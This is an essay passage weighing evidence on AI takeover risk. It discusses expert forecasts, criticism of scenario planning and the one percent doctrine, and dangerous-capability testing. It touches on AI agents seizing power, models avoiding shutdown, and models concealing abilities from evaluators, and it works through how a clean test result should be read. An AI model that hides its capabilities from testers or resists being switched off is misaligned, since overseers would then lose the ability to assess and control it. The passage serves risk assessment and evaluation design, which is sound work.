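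A commentary on the blog Naked Capitalism objects that researchers generally don't know in advance which questions to ask. That is a serious problem when trying to discover the unexpected effects of a new technology, but it matters less here because the takeover scenario already includes the mistakes people would make.

### Objections to a common standard

A shared standard can favour one side's values. In the institute's project, a disaster that killed seven billion people wouldn't have counted as an existential catastrophe if the survivors rebuilt, and neither would the lasting inequality that DAIR fears. According to *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025), people also set up anticipatory governance (efforts to steer a technology before its effects are clear) for different purposes, such as letting the public create alternative futures or questioning the futures that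 others prefer.

Critics and defenders can reduce this problem by separating facts from priorities. Someone who fears extinction and someone who fears that an AI agent will wrongly stop her benefits both need to know whether people can switch the agent off. The two sides can also use several definitions of disaster. When the institute asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the two groups' median forecasts were 32% and 1%, so they still disagreed greatly about a less extreme outcome. But values also affect which facts people pay to investigate, which is a good reason to let people with different fears help choose the indicators.

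Another worry is that a respectable method can make guesses look like knowledge. Montgomery and Nelson (2020), in *The Rise of the Futurists*, criticise what they call "futurethink", the use of fictional scenarios to predict the effects of AI and other new technologies. Since nobody can estimate the probabilities, planners concentrate on how bad each outcome would be. This can be useful, as in 2001, when an exercise about a smallpox attack showed American officials that hospitals couldn't handle a sudden rush of patients. But planners can become attached to the scenario they commissioned, and fear can make them ignore its probability.

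Montgomery and Nelson give an example from 1960, when 90% of RAND's nuclear war scenarios assumed a surprise attack on the United States, although such an attack was highly unlikely. Preparing for one meant keeping weapons on hair-trigger alert, which made an accidental war more likely. Montgomery and Nelson also complain that the paperclip story draws attention away from more likely dangers, including an AI that deliberately seizes power. They therefore object more to the paperclip story than to the idea of a takeover.

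These critics still want planners to use scenarios, but they ask for several at a time, including commonplace ones, with advice from experts and as few departures as possible from existing trends and abilities. The last condition excludes a lot of fantasy, but it could also exclude real surprises. In 2020, a story about 1,200 AI agents using a message board to plan a break-in might well have failed to meet it.

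Stating risks as numbers doesn't solve the problem of false authority either. One sceptic in the institute's project initially put the risk at 0.0000001%, or one in a billion, and discussion could not make such a figure reliable. Rahwan and colleagues warn that officials may fixate on uncertain estimates. Forecasters can make their guesses less misleading by publishing the full range of answers and the reasons for them. They should also include questions with early deadlines, so that everyone can see how often the forecasts are wrong.

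Some people would reject any minimum standard of plausibility because the stakes are so high, as Roache's principle allows. Several sceptics took this argument seriously. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," and another thought that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance.

High stakes can justify paying attention to a risk without justifying every precaution against it. Montgomery and Nelson describe the "one percent doctrine", under which a government treats a threat with a 1% chance of being real as a certainty. They blame it for the excessive alarm over Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. This reasoning multiplies the expected loss by 100, and to be consistent, the government must apply it to the dangers its own response creates. Critics and defenders could instead require more evidence for more burdensome precautions, as in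 Hansson's pistol example.

The hardest objection to answer is that decisive evidence of a takeover may arrive too late. A shared test can't remove that possibility, but testers can use it to look for dangerous abilities before anyone has lost control, and governments can decide in advance how to respond if testers find any. A few worried participants said they would be slightly reassured if METR found such abilities, because testers would have noticed the danger in time.

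A clean result is harder to interpret, because a capable AI might hide what it can do. Suppose the test never raises a false alarm and there is a 30% chance that a model can avoid being switched off. A clean result lowers that chance to about 4% if testers would detect the ability 90% of the time, but only to about 18% if they would detect it half the time.

Two people could therefore accept the same clean result and draw very different conclusions from it, because they disagree about how good the testers are. Researchers can also investigate the testers' skill, by training a model to conceal a known ability and counting how often testers find it. The count would be a less reliable guide to how testers would do with a future model that was better at hiding its abilities.
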